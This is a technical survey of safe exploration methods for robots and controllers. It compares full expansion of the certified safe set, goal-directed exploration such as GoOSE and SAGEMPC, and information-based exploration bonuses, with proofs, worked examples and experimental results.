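C has the widest interval, but measuring it again would achieve little. Its upper bound is below A's lower bound, so C cannot be the best setting, and it is too far from any uncertified setting to certify one. B cannot be the best either, but if its true value is close to 0.9, the setting 0.5 units away is safe. SafeOpt therefore considers only A, which might be the best, and B, which is an expander. It measures B because B's interval is wider.

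When Turchetta and colleagues extended the method to a moving rover in 2016, they dropped the search for a best point and kept the expanders. The rover takes the shortest safe route to the expander with the widest interval and measures there. It stops when no expanders remain or when the widest interval among them is no wider than a chosen tolerance, ε.

The SafeMDP experiment on the Mars map included a version that ignored expanders and measured the most uncertain move anywhere in the safe set. It stayed safe, but it explored only a small part of the safely reachable area in as many iterations as SafeMDP took to explore most of it. The comparison covers a single map, but the reason for the difference is general. A large safe set has a large interior, and most readings taken there cannot enlarge the set.

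The interior of the safe set matters more when the learner does not know the dynamics, because an error in predicting the first second of a motion carries into the predictions for the rest of it. In Berkenkamp and colleagues (2017), the learner picks the state and action whose next state has the widest prediction interval, anywhere in the region from which its controller can recover, and uses no expanders. As the previous section explained, this method assumes that the system can reach whichever state the learner picks.

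### Uncertainty as a cost in the plan

Model predictive control avoids that assumption by scoring whole trajectories that start from the machine's current state. Koller and colleagues (2018) worked out the safety side of the scheme. The controller predicts the region in which the machine could be at each step, keeps every such region within the constraints, and makes the last one lie inside a safe region where the fallback policy works. The controller in *Scalable Gaussian Process Regression via Deterministic Trigonometric Features* (2026) uses the same scheme with the exploration cost mentioned in the first section:

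J = −Σₜ Σⱼ σⱼ(zₜ).

Here zₜ is the planned state and input at step t, and σⱼ is the standard deviation of the model's prediction for the j-th state variable. A plan through familiar states might have standard deviations of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.2, which give a cost of −0.4. A plan with standard deviations of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.6 has a lower cost, −1.2, so the controller chooses it if it meets the constraints.

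The sum is easy to compute, but it overstates how much can be learned from a plan whose points lie close together. With the kernel from the first section and a noise variance of 0.1, two unmeasured points that each have a standard deviation of 1 give a sum of 2 wherever they are. Their information gain, defined below, falls from about 2.39 when the kernel value between them is 0.1 to about 1.84 when it is 0.9, because at the higher value the first reading provides much of the information in the second.

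The 2026 work tested the controller on a simulated pendulum in two ways. In static exploration, the experimenters reset the pendulum after each step, and the controller chose the starting state along with the inputs. In dynamic exploration, each plan started from wherever the pendulum had ended up. The tests compared an ordinary Gaussian process with an approximation that needs less computation because it represents the unknown function by a fixed list of sines and cosines. The computation needed to add a measurement to the approximation depends on the length of the list instead of the number of measurements so far.

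In the dynamic tests, averaged over 50 runs, the two models yielded similar amounts of information for every size of initial data set. In the static tests, averaged over 100 runs, the ordinary model's computing time per step rose as the initial data set grew, while the approximation's hardly changed. The approximation is therefore worth using only with large data sets.

These tests show that the cost function leads the pendulum to informative states, but not that a learner could use the information to certify a larger region as safe. The safe region in which each plan had to end stayed the same, and in the dynamic tests the experimenters trained the model once and did not update it with the new data.

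### Why the measuring has to end

Prajapat and colleagues proved in 2024 that a learner that measures only where the confidence width is at least ε will stop after a finite number of measurements. Their proof follows earlier work on Gaussian processes and compares the widths with the information that the measurements provide.

The information gain from a set of measurements is the amount by which they reduce uncertainty about the unknown function, in the sense of information theory. For a Gaussian process, a measurement at a point with standard deviation σ contributes

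½ log(1 + σ²/s²),

where s² is the noise variance. Let γ_N be the largest total that any N measurements could provide. Each measurement makes others less informative, so γ_N usually grows much more slowly than N.

Let wₙ be the confidence width at the n-th measured point just before the measurement, σₙ the standard deviation there, and βₙ the confidence multiplier at that time. The kernel is scaled so that σₙ is at most 1.

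1. The width is at most 2βₙσₙ, so wₙ² ≤ 4βₙ²σₙ².
2. The logarithm is concave, so for σₙ between 0 and 1, σₙ² ≤ log(1 + σₙ²/s²) / log(1 + 1/s²).
3. Together, these give wₙ² ≤ Cβₙ² × ½ log(1 + σₙ²/s²), with C = 8/log(1 + 1/s²).
4. Add up all N measurements. The multiplier never decreases, so β_N can replace every βₙ, and the logarithms add up to the total information gain. Therefore Σwₙ² ≤ Cβ_N²γ_N.
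5. Every width was at least ε, so the sum on the left is at least Nε².

The result is

N / (β_N²γ_N) ≤ C/ε².

If β_N²γ_N grows more slowly than N, the left side eventually exceeds any fixed number. The inequality then fails, so the learner must already have run out of points with a width of at least ε. The growth condition holds for the usual kernels on a bounded region if they describe sufficiently smooth functions. A rougher safety function has a larger γ_N, which raises the bound on the number of measurements.

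With a noise variance of 0.1, C is about 3.3. If β_N²γ_N stayed at 40, a learner would take at most 533 measurements with ε = 0.5 and at most 2,135 with ε = 0.25.

Halving ε multiplies the bound by at least four. Let N* be the largest N that satisfies the inequality for ε. Replacing ε with ε/2 makes the right side four times as large. Replacing N* with 4N* makes the numerator on the left four times as large and the denominator no smaller, so the left side grows at most fourfold and the inequality still holds. The new bound is therefore at least 4N*. It can be much higher. If β_N²γ_N grew like the square root of N, halving ε would multiply the bound by sixteen. A real run may need far fewer measurements than these upper bounds, but high precision at the edge still takes many.

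The corresponding bound for SafeMDP has an extra factor, the number of safely reachable states. Dividing the same terrain into cells half as wide roughly quadruples this factor. The 2024 bound does not have it. The 2024 bound also limits the total exploration time to N*(T + T_c), where a planned loop lasts at most T and crossing the known safe set takes at most T_c.

### What the learner has certified when it stops

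The full-exploration theorem of Prajapat and colleagues shows that the learner does not stop too early, up to the tolerance ε. With the chosen probability, the final certified set contains no unsafe state and includes every state that the machine could reach and return from while keeping the safety function at ε or more. In the earlier track example, where the true edge is at x = 3, the final certified edge lies between 2.8 and 3 under this guarantee for ε = 0.1.

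The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the learner has stopped, so every certified point it can reach and return from has a width below ε. Suppose also that it has missed a state it could have reached and returned from with a margin of ε.

1. A route leads from the known safe set to the missed state, and the upper bound is at least ε all along it.
2. The route starts inside the certified set and ends outside it, so it crosses the edge somewhere.
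3. At the edge, the lower bound is exactly zero.
4. The width there is therefore at least ε. But the edge belongs to the certified set, where every width is below ε, so no such missed state can exist.

The third step of the proof requires a machine that can turn back near the edge. A pendulum that can swing in only one direction cannot do this, because it detects an obstacle too late to avoid it.

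The proof uses the width only at the edge, so a learner can ignore most of the interior and still explore everything. This supports the use of expanders. A learner that knows a Lipschitz constant can limit its measurements to points that it has certified from their neighbours and whose own lower bound is still zero or less.

The learner also doesn't have to choose the most uncertain point. The proof that exploration stops requires the confidence interval at each measured point to be at least ε wide, and the proof that exploration is complete requires that no interval that wide remain. Neither depends on the order of the measurements. Earlier proofs, including the one for SafeMDP, required the learner to measure where the interval was widest every time. This is not a problem in software, but it can send a rover back and forth across the safe set, and Turchetta and colleagues acknowledged that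 their rule could lead to long drives between measurements. If any interval at least ε wide is enough, a car can measure at a nearby point or at one on the way to a goal.

In the ten simulated environments described in the previous section, Prajapat and colleagues also tested a third version of their method, which replanned after each measurement and used a Lipschitz constant. This version finished soonest because it could certify more of the environment as safe from the same data and stopped as soon as every expander was narrower than ε.

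The conditions were favourable because the researchers drew the safety functions from a Gaussian process, which guaranteed that the model's main assumption held, and gave the robot the true Lipschitz constant. All three versions also sent the robot toward the most uncertain place it could reach, so the runs do not show how much the weaker condition reduces travel.

### Expanding first and doing the task afterwards

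*ActSafe* applies the same idea to policies. For a fixed number of episodes, the learner first ignores the task and collects an intrinsic reward, which the program generates for itself. At each step, this reward is the size of the model's standard deviation. The learner then pursues the task within the enlarged safe set.

A policy π joins the safe set if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

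P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ d.

Here d is the cost budget, P(π′) is the highest expected cost of π′ under any model that fits the data, and D(π, π′) bounds how much more π could cost than π′. This is the Lipschitz rule from the track, applied to policies instead of positions. Suppose the budget is 5 and the worst-case cost of π′ is 3. Then any policy π with D(π, π′) of at most 2 can join the safe set. If new data bring the worst-case cost down to 2.2, the limit on D rises to 2.8. Uncertainty along the trajectories of safe policies keeps P high, so reducing it expands the set.

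As and colleagues prove that, with a chosen probability, every episode's policy keeps the expected cost within the budget. They also prove that after enough episodes, the learner can pick a policy within ε of the best one obtainable through a given number of expansions. The required number of episodes grows at least with 1/ε², as in the bound above. It also contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that factor by 64. The theorem establishes that the process ends, but it doesn't show how long a real robot should explore.

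*ActSafe* reports tests with Gaussian processes on a pendulum and a cart with a pole. The learner explored for ten episodes without a task, then used its model to plan how to swing the pole up. It incurred no safety cost during exploration, unlike a version that relied on the model's average prediction and OPAX, an exploration algorithm with no safety constraint. Because it was more cautious, it ended with a lower task reward than either of them.

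For larger problems, As and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with several neural networks and measured uncertainty by the disagreement between them. They tested this version on Safety-Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with camera images as input. An untrained network cannot predict what is safe, so every algorithm in the comparison began with 200,000 steps of data collection, less than 5% of the total, in which violations did not count. The researchers also tuned the strength of the safety penalty by hand, so the theorem does not cover these runs.

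Over ten runs per task, *ActSafe* violated the constraints much less than the other algorithms. It scored slightly lower than LAMBDA, an earlier algorithm that pursues the task from the start, so the expansion stage did not lead to better final performance on these tasks. Its fewer violations are not clear evidence for expansion either, because *ActSafe* also treats uncertainty more pessimistically.

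The evidence is better for tasks with sparse rewards, where the robot earns nothing until it reaches the goal. As and colleagues built three such tasks and compared *ActSafe* with a version that followed only the task reward. *ActSafe* did substantially better on all three and violated the constraint once. On a sparse version of the cart-and-pole problem, they also tested a learner that added uncertainty to the task reward as a bonus. That learner and *ActSafe* were the only ones to find useful policies, and *ActSafe* found the better one. This last comparison is direct evidence for expanding first, but it comes from a single simulated task.

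### Less computing and more driving

Systematic exploration produces a lot of data, which slows Gaussian processes down. CoLSAFE-MDP, which Murali and colleagues presented in September 2026, instead uses the weighted average described in the first section. It also has two stages. In the first, the rover goes to the expander with the widest interval. An expander here is a certified state one move from a state that might be safe but is not yet certified. If there are no expanders, the rover goes to the most uncertain certified state. The second stage, in which the rover collects reward, begins only when uncertainty is low enough throughout the certified set.

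The proof that the first stage ends is a simple counting argument. Suppose N measurements near a state are always enough to bring its width below the target. The rover can then choose each state as its destination at most N times. With |S| states and at most D moves between any two of them, the first stage takes at most D|S|N moves. This argument requires only a Lipschitz constant, not a measure of information gain. However, the bound is loose and depends on how finely the map is divided.

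The permanent error of the weighted average also limits how small the target can be. With the settings in the experiments, the bounds are always at least 0.08 from the estimate. With the discount factor of 0.99 that Murali and colleagues used, the guarantee therefore allows the final policy to fall short of the best safe one by slightly more than 16, on a scale where a reward of 1 at every step would add up to 100.

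On a 40 by 40 grid of real Martian terrain, they compared CoLSAFE-MDP with SNO-MDP, a 2020 algorithm by Wachi and Sui that uses Gaussian processes:

| | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Computing time, exploration | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time, collecting reward | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
| Mean reward of the final policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |

Exploration took about a fourteenth of the computing time. On a smaller artificial grid, computing time barely changed as the number of iterations increased from 50 to 300, while SNO-MDP's time rose steeply.

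Murali and colleagues also report that CoLSAFE-MDP certified nearly three times as many safe states as SNO-MDP on Mars, 1,979 against 674. But 1,979 cannot be a count of distinct cells, because the grid has only 1,600 and about a sixth of them are unsafe. The comparison was also uneven, because this version of SNO-MDP stops expanding as soon as its best plan leads back into the interior of the safe set.

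The algorithm that stopped expanding when further expansion no longer seemed worthwhile ended with a much poorer policy than the one that kept expanding, as expected from the completeness argument. But the two algorithms also used different estimators and settings, and they earned about the same reward on the artificial grid.

Murali and colleagues' method saves computing time, but they note that it expands the safe set more cautiously and needs more iterations. For a rover, each iteration means driving somewhere and taking a reading, which can take far longer than the computation saved.

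### The charge of wasted samples

The usual objection is that a learner with a specific task does not need a complete map. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause raised it in 2019, three years after presenting SafeMDP. Prajapat and colleagues agree that maximum exploration "can be wasteful" when the aim is to reach a goal. Halving ε at least quadruples the bound on measurements, so mapping irrelevant areas precisely can take a great many of them.

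Defenders of systematic expansion can reply that the learner does not know in advance which areas are irrelevant. A learner that always moves to the best place it has certified as safe so far can get stuck at a local optimum when a better place lies just outside the certified area. In one simulation by Prajapat and colleagues, a car had to explore almost the whole area before it found a way around a large obstacle to its goal, even though it was using a goal-directed version of the method. The sparse-reward tests of *ActSafe* also support this reply, because a reward that is zero almost everywhere does not indicate which way to expand.

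A learner can also avoid some of the waste. If it measures only at the edge of the safe set, it skips most of the interior, and if it may choose any sufficiently uncertain point, it can travel less. The same measurements can also serve several tasks. In the pendulum and cart tests, *ActSafe* explored before it had a task and then used the same model to plan the swing-up. A robot that will receive many different jobs in the same place can use what it learns from exploration for all of them.

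The reply is weaker for a robot with a single job and expensive measurements. To avoid getting stuck, such a robot must sometimes explore areas that offer no immediate reward, but that does not mean it must explore all of them. If no reachable place could be better than the best one found, even on the most optimistic estimate consistent with the data, further measurements cannot improve the result, however uncertain the rest of the map is.

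## The case for exploring only toward a goal

In 2019, Turchetta and colleagues argued against full exploration using the example of a tuning problem in which the best setting is already certified as safe. An algorithm that expands the safe set first still takes many of its measurements along the edge of that set, where no result can change which setting is best.

### A planner with a safety check attached

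Their alternative, GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), is an add-on. Good algorithms already exist for finding the best point or the shortest path when nothing can go wrong. GoOSE lets such an algorithm choose the targets and handles only the question of safety. For a rover, it works like this:

1. The ordinary planner proposes a target from the optimistic set.
2. If the target is also in the pessimistic set, the rover goes there, and the planner uses the result to propose the next target.
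3. If it isn't, GoOSE ranks the points whose safety is still in doubt. One possible priority rule is how cheaply a path through the optimistic set leads from each point to the target.
4. GoOSE finds the highest-ranked point that a measurement on certified ground could certify directly. Only places where the confidence width is still above the tolerance ε count. If several places qualify, the rover measures at the one with the widest interval.
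5. The measurement updates both sets. If the target is now certified, the rover visits it. If the target has dropped out of the optimistic set, the planner has to propose another. Otherwise, GoOSE returns to step 3.

Suppose the certified part of a track runs from x = 0 to x = 5, the target is at x = 7, and the map has a point every half metre. The safety function again changes by at most 1 per metre, ε is 0.1, and only measurements at the two ends could certify anything new. The safety value lies between 0 and 0.9 at x = 0 and between 0 and 0.7 at x = 5. SafeMDP would send the rover to x = 0 because the interval is wider there. GoOSE instead goes through the uncertified points in order of priority, starting with the target. Even a value of 0.7 at x = 5 would certify the track only up to x = 5.7, so the first point on the list that a measurement could certify is x = 5.5. GoOSE therefore sends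 the rover to x = 5.

If the lower bound at x = 5 rises to 0.5, the point at 5.5 joins the safe set and the rover can continue. If the upper bound falls below 0.6 first, it is too low to certify 5.5 once the tolerance is subtracted. That point and everything beyond it leave the optimistic set, so the planner has to give up the target.

### Why the order of measurements does not matter

The priority rule in step 3 serves as an exploration bonus, and the main theorem about GoOSE holds for any such rule. The theorem guarantees that, with a chosen probability, the rover never visits an unsafe point. It also limits the number of safety measurements, however many targets the planner proposes. By the time the rover reaches that limit, it has certified everything that full exploration would have certified, up to the tolerance ε.

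The proof counts measurements place by place, like the one for CoLSAFE-MDP. If T measurements are enough at any one place and the rover can safely reach |R| places, the rover takes at most |R| × T measurements, in any order. The same limit therefore applies even if the rule ranks the places farthest from the target first. Giving every place the same priority reproduces SafeMDP's choice of measurements.

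The choice of bonus therefore does not change the worst-case guarantee. It affects only how quickly the learner gets what it needs in practice, which has to be measured in experiments because it cannot be predicted from the theorem.

A second result is that, if the planner always responds to the same data in the same way, the rover ends up visiting the same targets the planner would have chosen if given the final safe set at the start. A planner guaranteed to find the best point in a known region therefore still finds it here, though it needs extra safety measurements.

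### Fewer samples, but more driving than one rival

Turchetta and colleagues first tested GoOSE on tuning problems, using 40 random functions of one setting and 10 of two settings. They compared it with SafeOpt and with StageOpt, a later algorithm that expands the safe set before it optimises. GoOSE approached the best safe setting faster than either, especially with two settings, because the edge of a two-dimensional region contains more irrelevant points. However, they used the same function for performance and safety, so settings near the edge performed poorly and every measurement there counted against the algorithm that made it.

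The other tests required a rover to find a safe path to a given destination. One of the rivals, SEO, dates from 2018, when Wachi, Sui and colleagues described it in *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes*. At each step, SEO solves two planning problems, one that treats all uncertain ground as safe and one that treats it as unsafe. The difference between the two values is its exploration bonus. The rover moves to the certified neighbouring state with the highest

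J_pess + η(J_opt − J_pess),

where J_pess and J_opt are the pessimistic and optimistic values and η is a weight between 0 and 1. With η = 0.5, a move towards a known site worth 4 in both problems scores 4. A move towards the edge that is worth 2 if the uncertain ground is unsafe and 8 if it is safe scores 5, so the rover heads for the edge. If the uncertain ground could not improve the plan, the two values are equal and the bonus is zero, however little the rover knows about that ground.

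In the 2018 tests on two maps of Mars, the rover earned reward only inside a region of scientific interest. SEO collected rewards of 36 and 67, compared with 5 and 0 for SafeMDP, which ignores reward. SEO also explored less of each map. However, the only theoretical result about SEO's performance is asymptotic, and SEO may fail to find a safe path that exists.

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE, SEO and SafeMDP in 800 synthetic worlds, with 100 at each of eight sizes from 20 to 90 squares a side. SafeMDP needed about 2.5 times as many samples as GoOSE to find a first safe path. They then ran 64 scenarios on terrain from 16 locations on Mars, using maps 1 to 1.5 kilometres across. These are the results as percentages of SafeMDP's:

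| | GoOSE | SEO |
|---|---|---|
| Samples needed to find the first path | 30.0% | 38.4% |
| Cost of the route driven while exploring | 12.7% | 0.7% |
| Computing time per iteration | 37.8% | 518% |

Both goal-directed methods needed far fewer samples than SafeMDP. GoOSE needed about a fifth fewer samples than SEO but about 18 times as much driving, because its priority rule ignored how far the rover was from the next measurement. Turchetta and colleagues suggest lowering the priority of distant points, but they did not test this. SEO's result is more attractive for a rover that measures quickly but drives slowly, although SEO needed nearly 14 times as much computation per iteration and might never find a path.

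The runs also used a fixed confidence multiplier of 3 and no Lipschitz constant, so they show the method's speed in practice but do not meet the theorem's conditions.

### Getting stuck in front of a wall

A simpler way to pursue a goal is to go to the certified point closest to it, measure there and repeat. Suppose a car's destination is directly behind a long wall. The car drives up to the wall and stops at the certified point nearest the destination. Every other certified point is farther away, so the car keeps measuring the same spot and never explores the ground it would have to cross to get around the wall.

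SAGEMPC, the MPC scheme that Prajapat and colleagues presented in 2024, has a goal-directed form that avoids this. It uses an optimistic goal, which is the best place to stop anywhere in the optimistic set, provided that the car could get there and back if the optimistic estimate were right. It also requires every measurement to have a minimum uncertainty. Among the points x that the car can safely reach and return from, the controller picks the one that minimises

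dist(x, optimistic goal), subject to w(x) ≥ ε,

where w(x) is the confidence width at x. Once the car has measured the spot in front of the wall precisely enough, that spot no longer qualifies. The car has to choose the next-closest place where it can still learn something, which may be a little farther along the wall, and so it works its way round.

Exploration ends once the best certified place is at least as good as the optimistic goal, and the car then goes to that place. If the destination turns out to be inside an obstacle, it drops out of the optimistic set, and the optimistic goal becomes the best place that the data have not ruled out.

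The designer can define dist as straight-line distance, driving time or a mixture of distance and task loss. *ABC-LMPC* uses a similar exploration cost, the distance to a desired starting state, which a later section discusses.

Prajapat and colleagues prove that the car's average excess loss falls in proportion to 1/τ, where τ is the total running time. The excess is measured against the loss at the best place the car could safely reach with a margin of ε. This result follows from the limit on exploration time. Suppose exploration lasts at most 100 seconds, and the car's loss during that time is never more than 5 units above the loss at the best place. The total excess is then at most 500, so the average excess is at most 0.5 after 1,000 seconds and 0.05 after 10,000.

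The same controller can carry out full exploration if the designer makes the most uncertain point in the optimistic set its goal and lets it stop only when no sufficiently uncertain point remains. The method of returning safely stays the same.

For the goal-directed test, the researchers again ran each version of their method 40 times, with random goals, some of them unsafe. Every version brought the robot to the best safe position available. Replanning after each measurement made the robot faster, as it had in the full-exploration test. Restricting measurements to expanders helped less than before, because a robot heading for a goal already measures mostly near the edge. Because every version was goal-directed, the test could not measure how much exploration the goal saves.

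Another simulation used a car that had to steer in wide curves. In the environment with the large obstacle, the car explored nearly everything and took 146 measurements to reach its goal. In another environment, the goal was unsafe, and the car settled at the best reachable position without exploring the whole area. How much exploration a goal saves therefore depends heavily on the terrain.

### Practising somewhere safer

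The most useful measurement for reaching a goal may be far from the goal itself. Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2021), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, describe a tightrope walker who has to cross between two tall buildings and can learn how on a similar rope a metre off the ground.

The Analogous Safe-state Exploration (ASE) algorithm works in environments where actions have random outcomes with unknown probabilities. The designer supplies a list of analogies. Each analogy matches the outcomes of one action to those of another and limits how far their probabilities can differ. If a step on the low rope and a step on the high rope move the walker in exactly the same way, the difference is zero, and everything learned on one rope applies to the other.

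ASE first computes an optimistic policy, which is the best policy under the most favourable dynamics that fit the data. If every action this policy might lead to is certified as safe, the learner follows it. Otherwise, it practises certified actions that resemble the uncertain ones along the way, including those needed to return. It does not practise actions that would only help to certify some other part of the environment.

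This requires strong prior knowledge. The analogies have to be right and cover the way back from each new action. The learner also needs to know a minimum probability for every possible outcome, because otherwise no amount of practice could rule out a rare fall. If that minimum is 10%, the chance of never seeing a particular possible outcome in 100 attempts is at most about 1 in 38,000.

Roderick and colleagues tested ASE in a grid world of separate islands and in a platform game, with five trials each. One baseline was an undirected version of ASE that enlarged the safe set in every direction. ASE took far fewer suboptimal steps than this version and the other safe algorithms before settling on a good policy. Comparing the two versions of ASE tests goal-directed exploration more directly than comparing GoOSE with SafeMDP, because the two versions differ mainly in where they expand the safe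 set.

None of the safe algorithms entered a dangerous state. MBIE, which also explores toward the goal but has no safety constraint, entered an average of 85 in the grid world and 83 in the game. As with GoOSE, the theorem about ASE does not capture the advantage of guidance, so the evidence for that advantage comes from these small simulations.

### Pursuing a goal on slippery ground

GoOSE assumes that a rover always reaches the state it is sent to. *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, the 2026 method by Shinde and colleagues, uses a sampling rule based on GoOSE's but drops this assumption. It ranks uncertain states by how close they are to the target, then looks for certified states that are still uncertain and whose measurement could certify the highest-ranked ones. On a grid, the robot's route to the chosen state must also pass the arrival and return checks described earlier.

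The researchers compared it with a version of GoOSE that ignored randomness, modified to check whether its next intended state was safe and replan if not. In the grid tests, a move went as intended only 35% of the time and otherwise ended on one of two neighbouring diagonals. In the object tests, a simulated robot arm had to push past identical-looking containers of different weights without tipping any of them more than about 18 degrees.

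| Test | Method | Reached the goal | Violated safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, 80 runs | GoOSE baseline | 35% | 65% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 100% | 0% |
| Continuous terrain, 425 runs | GoOSE baseline | 41.8% | 49.8% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer | 70.4% | 6.8% |
| | The same, with relaxed bounds | 88.5% | 9.9% |
| Objects, 55 runs | GoOSE baseline | 36.4% | 50.9% |
| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, less assumed noise | 81.8% | 3.6% |
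| | Safe Stochastic Explorer, more assumed noise | 76.4% | 0% |

Both methods chose their measurements with the same kind of goal-directed rule, so the large differences come from how they handled randomness. The results are evidence that a good sampling rule cannot make up for a poor model of where the robot might end up. They do not show whether aiming for a goal is better than exploring everything, because the comparison included no undirected method.

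The continuous tests also show how caution can keep a robot from its goal. About 23% of runs with the standard version neither reached the goal nor violated safety. In the relaxed version, the robot lowered its confidence multiplier by 1% whenever it ran out of places to measure, down to a minimum of 1.45. This reduced such runs to under 2% but raised violations by about three percentage points.

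Shinde and colleagues also tried the method on a real robot arm, using crisp tubes weighted with rocks and packing foam. In two layouts, the arm reached the other side of the table without tipping any tube past the limit. A controller that headed straight for the goal knocked tubes over.

### When the next goal lies elsewhere

The main objection is that a safe set grown for one goal may be of little use for the next. A rover that has certified a corridor to a site in the east has learned almost nothing about the west. If its next job is in the west, it has to start exploring again from the edge of its safe set, while a rover that mapped everything first could set off immediately.

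Wachi and Sui, who had both worked on SEO, later chose to expand the safe region first. Their 2020 paper, *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, presents SNO-MDP, which enlarges the safe region in one stage and collects reward in the next. Expanding first let them guarantee both safety and a nearly optimal reward. SEO does not guarantee both.

One reply is that the theorem about GoOSE limits the total number of measurements across all targets. If the limit for a map is 2,000, the rover takes at most 2,000 measurements whether it has one goal or fifty. In the worst case, pursuing the goals one at a time reaches the same limit as mapping everything first. If the goals are few or close together, much of the map may never need measuring. The safe set also never shrinks, so a corridor that the rover certified for one job remains available for every later one.

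But the theorem limits the number of measurements, not the distance driven. A rover with goals in the east, then the west, then the east again may travel back to places it could have measured on its first trip. The navigation tests of GoOSE, SAGEMPC and *Safe Stochastic Explorer* each gave the robot a single destination, so they do not show how much extra driving this would cause. Exploring for each job as it comes up also delays the start of each job, which matters if the job is urgent.

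Mapping an area in advance for many tasks is also useful only if the area stays the same. When Shinde and colleagues' robot arm pushes a container aside, a position certified as safe for some future goal may become unsafe before anyone sets that goal.

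## The case for measuring information about safety instead of novelty

Whether a learner explores everything or only what lies on the way to a goal, it has to estimate how useful each measurement will be. Most of the methods so far base this estimate on the place being measured, usually on the width of the confidence interval there. But the learner has already classified that place as safe to visit. It still has to determine whether other places are safe, and measuring a poorly known spot may not help with that at all. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) therefore call uncertainty about the constraint "only a proxy objective" in *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, and propose a bonus for information about safety itself.

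### Five bonuses and two places to measure

Suppose that a place is safe if its safety value g is at least 0, and that the rover's confidence bounds lie two standard deviations above and below its estimate. The rover can measure at two certified places and has not yet measured at either.

The first is a dust bowl in the middle of the safe set, where the estimate of g is 5 with a standard deviation of 1. Blowing dust disturbs the instrument, so readings scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 2. The second is a ledge at the edge of the safe set, where the estimate is 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so the lower bound is 0. Readings there have a standard deviation of only 0.1.

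The rover is not allowed to enter the slope just past the ledge. The slope's estimated safety value is 0, so it is as likely to be safe as unsafe. The safety values of the slope and the ledge have a correlation of 0.9, while the dust bowl is too far away for a measurement there to provide information about either.

These are the five bonuses, where f(x) is the model's prediction for place x, y is the reading, and s is the standard deviation of the noise:

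- Count-based novelty is 1/√(N + 1) for a place with N earlier visits.
- Prediction error is (y − f(x))². Its expected value is σ² + s², because both ignorance and noise make the prediction miss.
- Ensemble disagreement is the variance of the predictions of several models trained on the same data. Suppose three models predict 4, 5 and 6 for the dust bowl, and 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8 for the ledge.
- Posterior standard deviation is σ(x), from the Gaussian process.
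- Mutual information is the amount by which a reading is expected to reduce uncertainty about something else, in this case whether the slope is safe. If p is the probability that the slope is unsafe, its entropy is H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), and the bonus is H now minus the expected H after the reading.

| Bonus | Dust bowl | Ledge |
|---|---|---|
| Count-based novelty | 1 | 1 |
| Expected prediction error | 5 | 0.37 |
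| Ensemble disagreement | 1 | 0.36 |
| Posterior standard deviation | 1 | 0.6 |
| Information about the slope's safety | 0 bits | 0.52 bits |

The ledge is the right choice, since no reading in the dust can enlarge the safe set. Only the last bonus picks it outright.

The other bonuses misdirect the rover to different degrees. With prediction error, the rover never leaves the dust, because the expected error there cannot fall below 4 however many readings it takes. With the posterior standard deviation, the rover takes eight readings in the dust before σ drops below 0.6 and the ledge has the larger bonus. Ensemble disagreement gives much the same result if the models represent the uncertainty well. The count bonus is the same for both places at first and then splits the visits evenly. If it counted distinct readings instead of places, it would favour the dust, where readings rarely repeat.

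The dust bowl is not an expander, so SafeOpt would avoid it. But when SafeOpt chooses between a dusty expander and a clean one, it compares only the widths of their confidence intervals and ignores the noise.

### Ignoring noise is not enough

Researchers on curiosity in reinforcement learning call this trap the noisy-TV problem, after a program that keeps watching television static. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) replaces prediction error with learning progress, which is how much the model's error has fallen since its last update. The model's error on static stops falling, so the bonus for watching it fades.

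They tested the idea on a simulated car in a valley, adding a control that froze the car and showed the learner random observations. Without this control, the learner reached 91% of the state space using ensemble disagreement and 77% using learning progress. With it, coverage fell to 61% and 67%, though the drop for learning progress is small compared with the variation across the five runs. Using a form of prediction error, coverage fell from 91% to 13%.

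Another remedy is a bonus for information gain, the reduction in uncertainty about the model's unknown quantities. *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* proves that such bonuses fall to zero once the learner is certain enough about the environment.

Viteri and colleagues show that the exact form of the bonus matters. On their alarm machine, a bonus for surprising observations makes the program wrongly skip the inspection, just as the count bonus does. A bonus for changes in belief can fail too. In another of their examples, a program can either see four hidden bits at once or see three of them one after another and never learn the fourth. If the bonus is the total absolute change in the probabilities of the sixteen possible worlds, seeing all four bits gives a bonus of 1.875 and seeing three gives 3, so the program chooses to learn less. Information gain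 ranks the options correctly, at 4 bits and 3 bits.

They also prove that if there are finitely many possible worlds, each with a nonzero prior probability, a policy that gathers strictly better evidence always has a higher undiscounted total of information gain. This can fail with infinitely many worlds. On the alarm machine, the undiscounted total is the same whether or not the program inspects, although any discounting makes inspection the better choice.

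These results concern learning about the whole world, and a safe learner may not need to know most of it. Suppose the dust bowl is bare rock instead, with readings as clean as those on the ledge. By the earlier formula for information gain, a reading on the ledge provides 2.6 bits about the ledge's own safety value, and a reading on the rock provides 3.3 bits about the rock's. A bonus for this information would have kept the rover away from the dust, where a reading provides only 0.16 bits, but it sends the rover to the rock. Nothing the rover learns there would help it decide whether the slope is safe.

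### Curiosity next to lava

*From Curiosity to Competence* (Mantiuk, Zhou and Wu, 2025) tested curiosity without a separate safety mechanism by placing a learner in a grid-world maze with walls, slippery ice and lava that ended the episode. The study compared bonuses for novelty, information gain and empowerment, which measures how much the learner's actions control what happens next.

In the simpler of the two set-ups, where the program received its position and direction directly, information gain led to the most thorough exploration over 10,000 steps but also to many deaths. The bonus stayed high on the ice, even though no amount of experience could make the ice predictable, and the learner kept slipping from there into the lava. With empowerment alone, the learner never died, but it never left its starting state. Adding the two bonuses gave more discoveries per death, because the learner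 explored most of the maze but avoided places where it had little control. The pattern was weaker in a learner that had to build its own representation from images.

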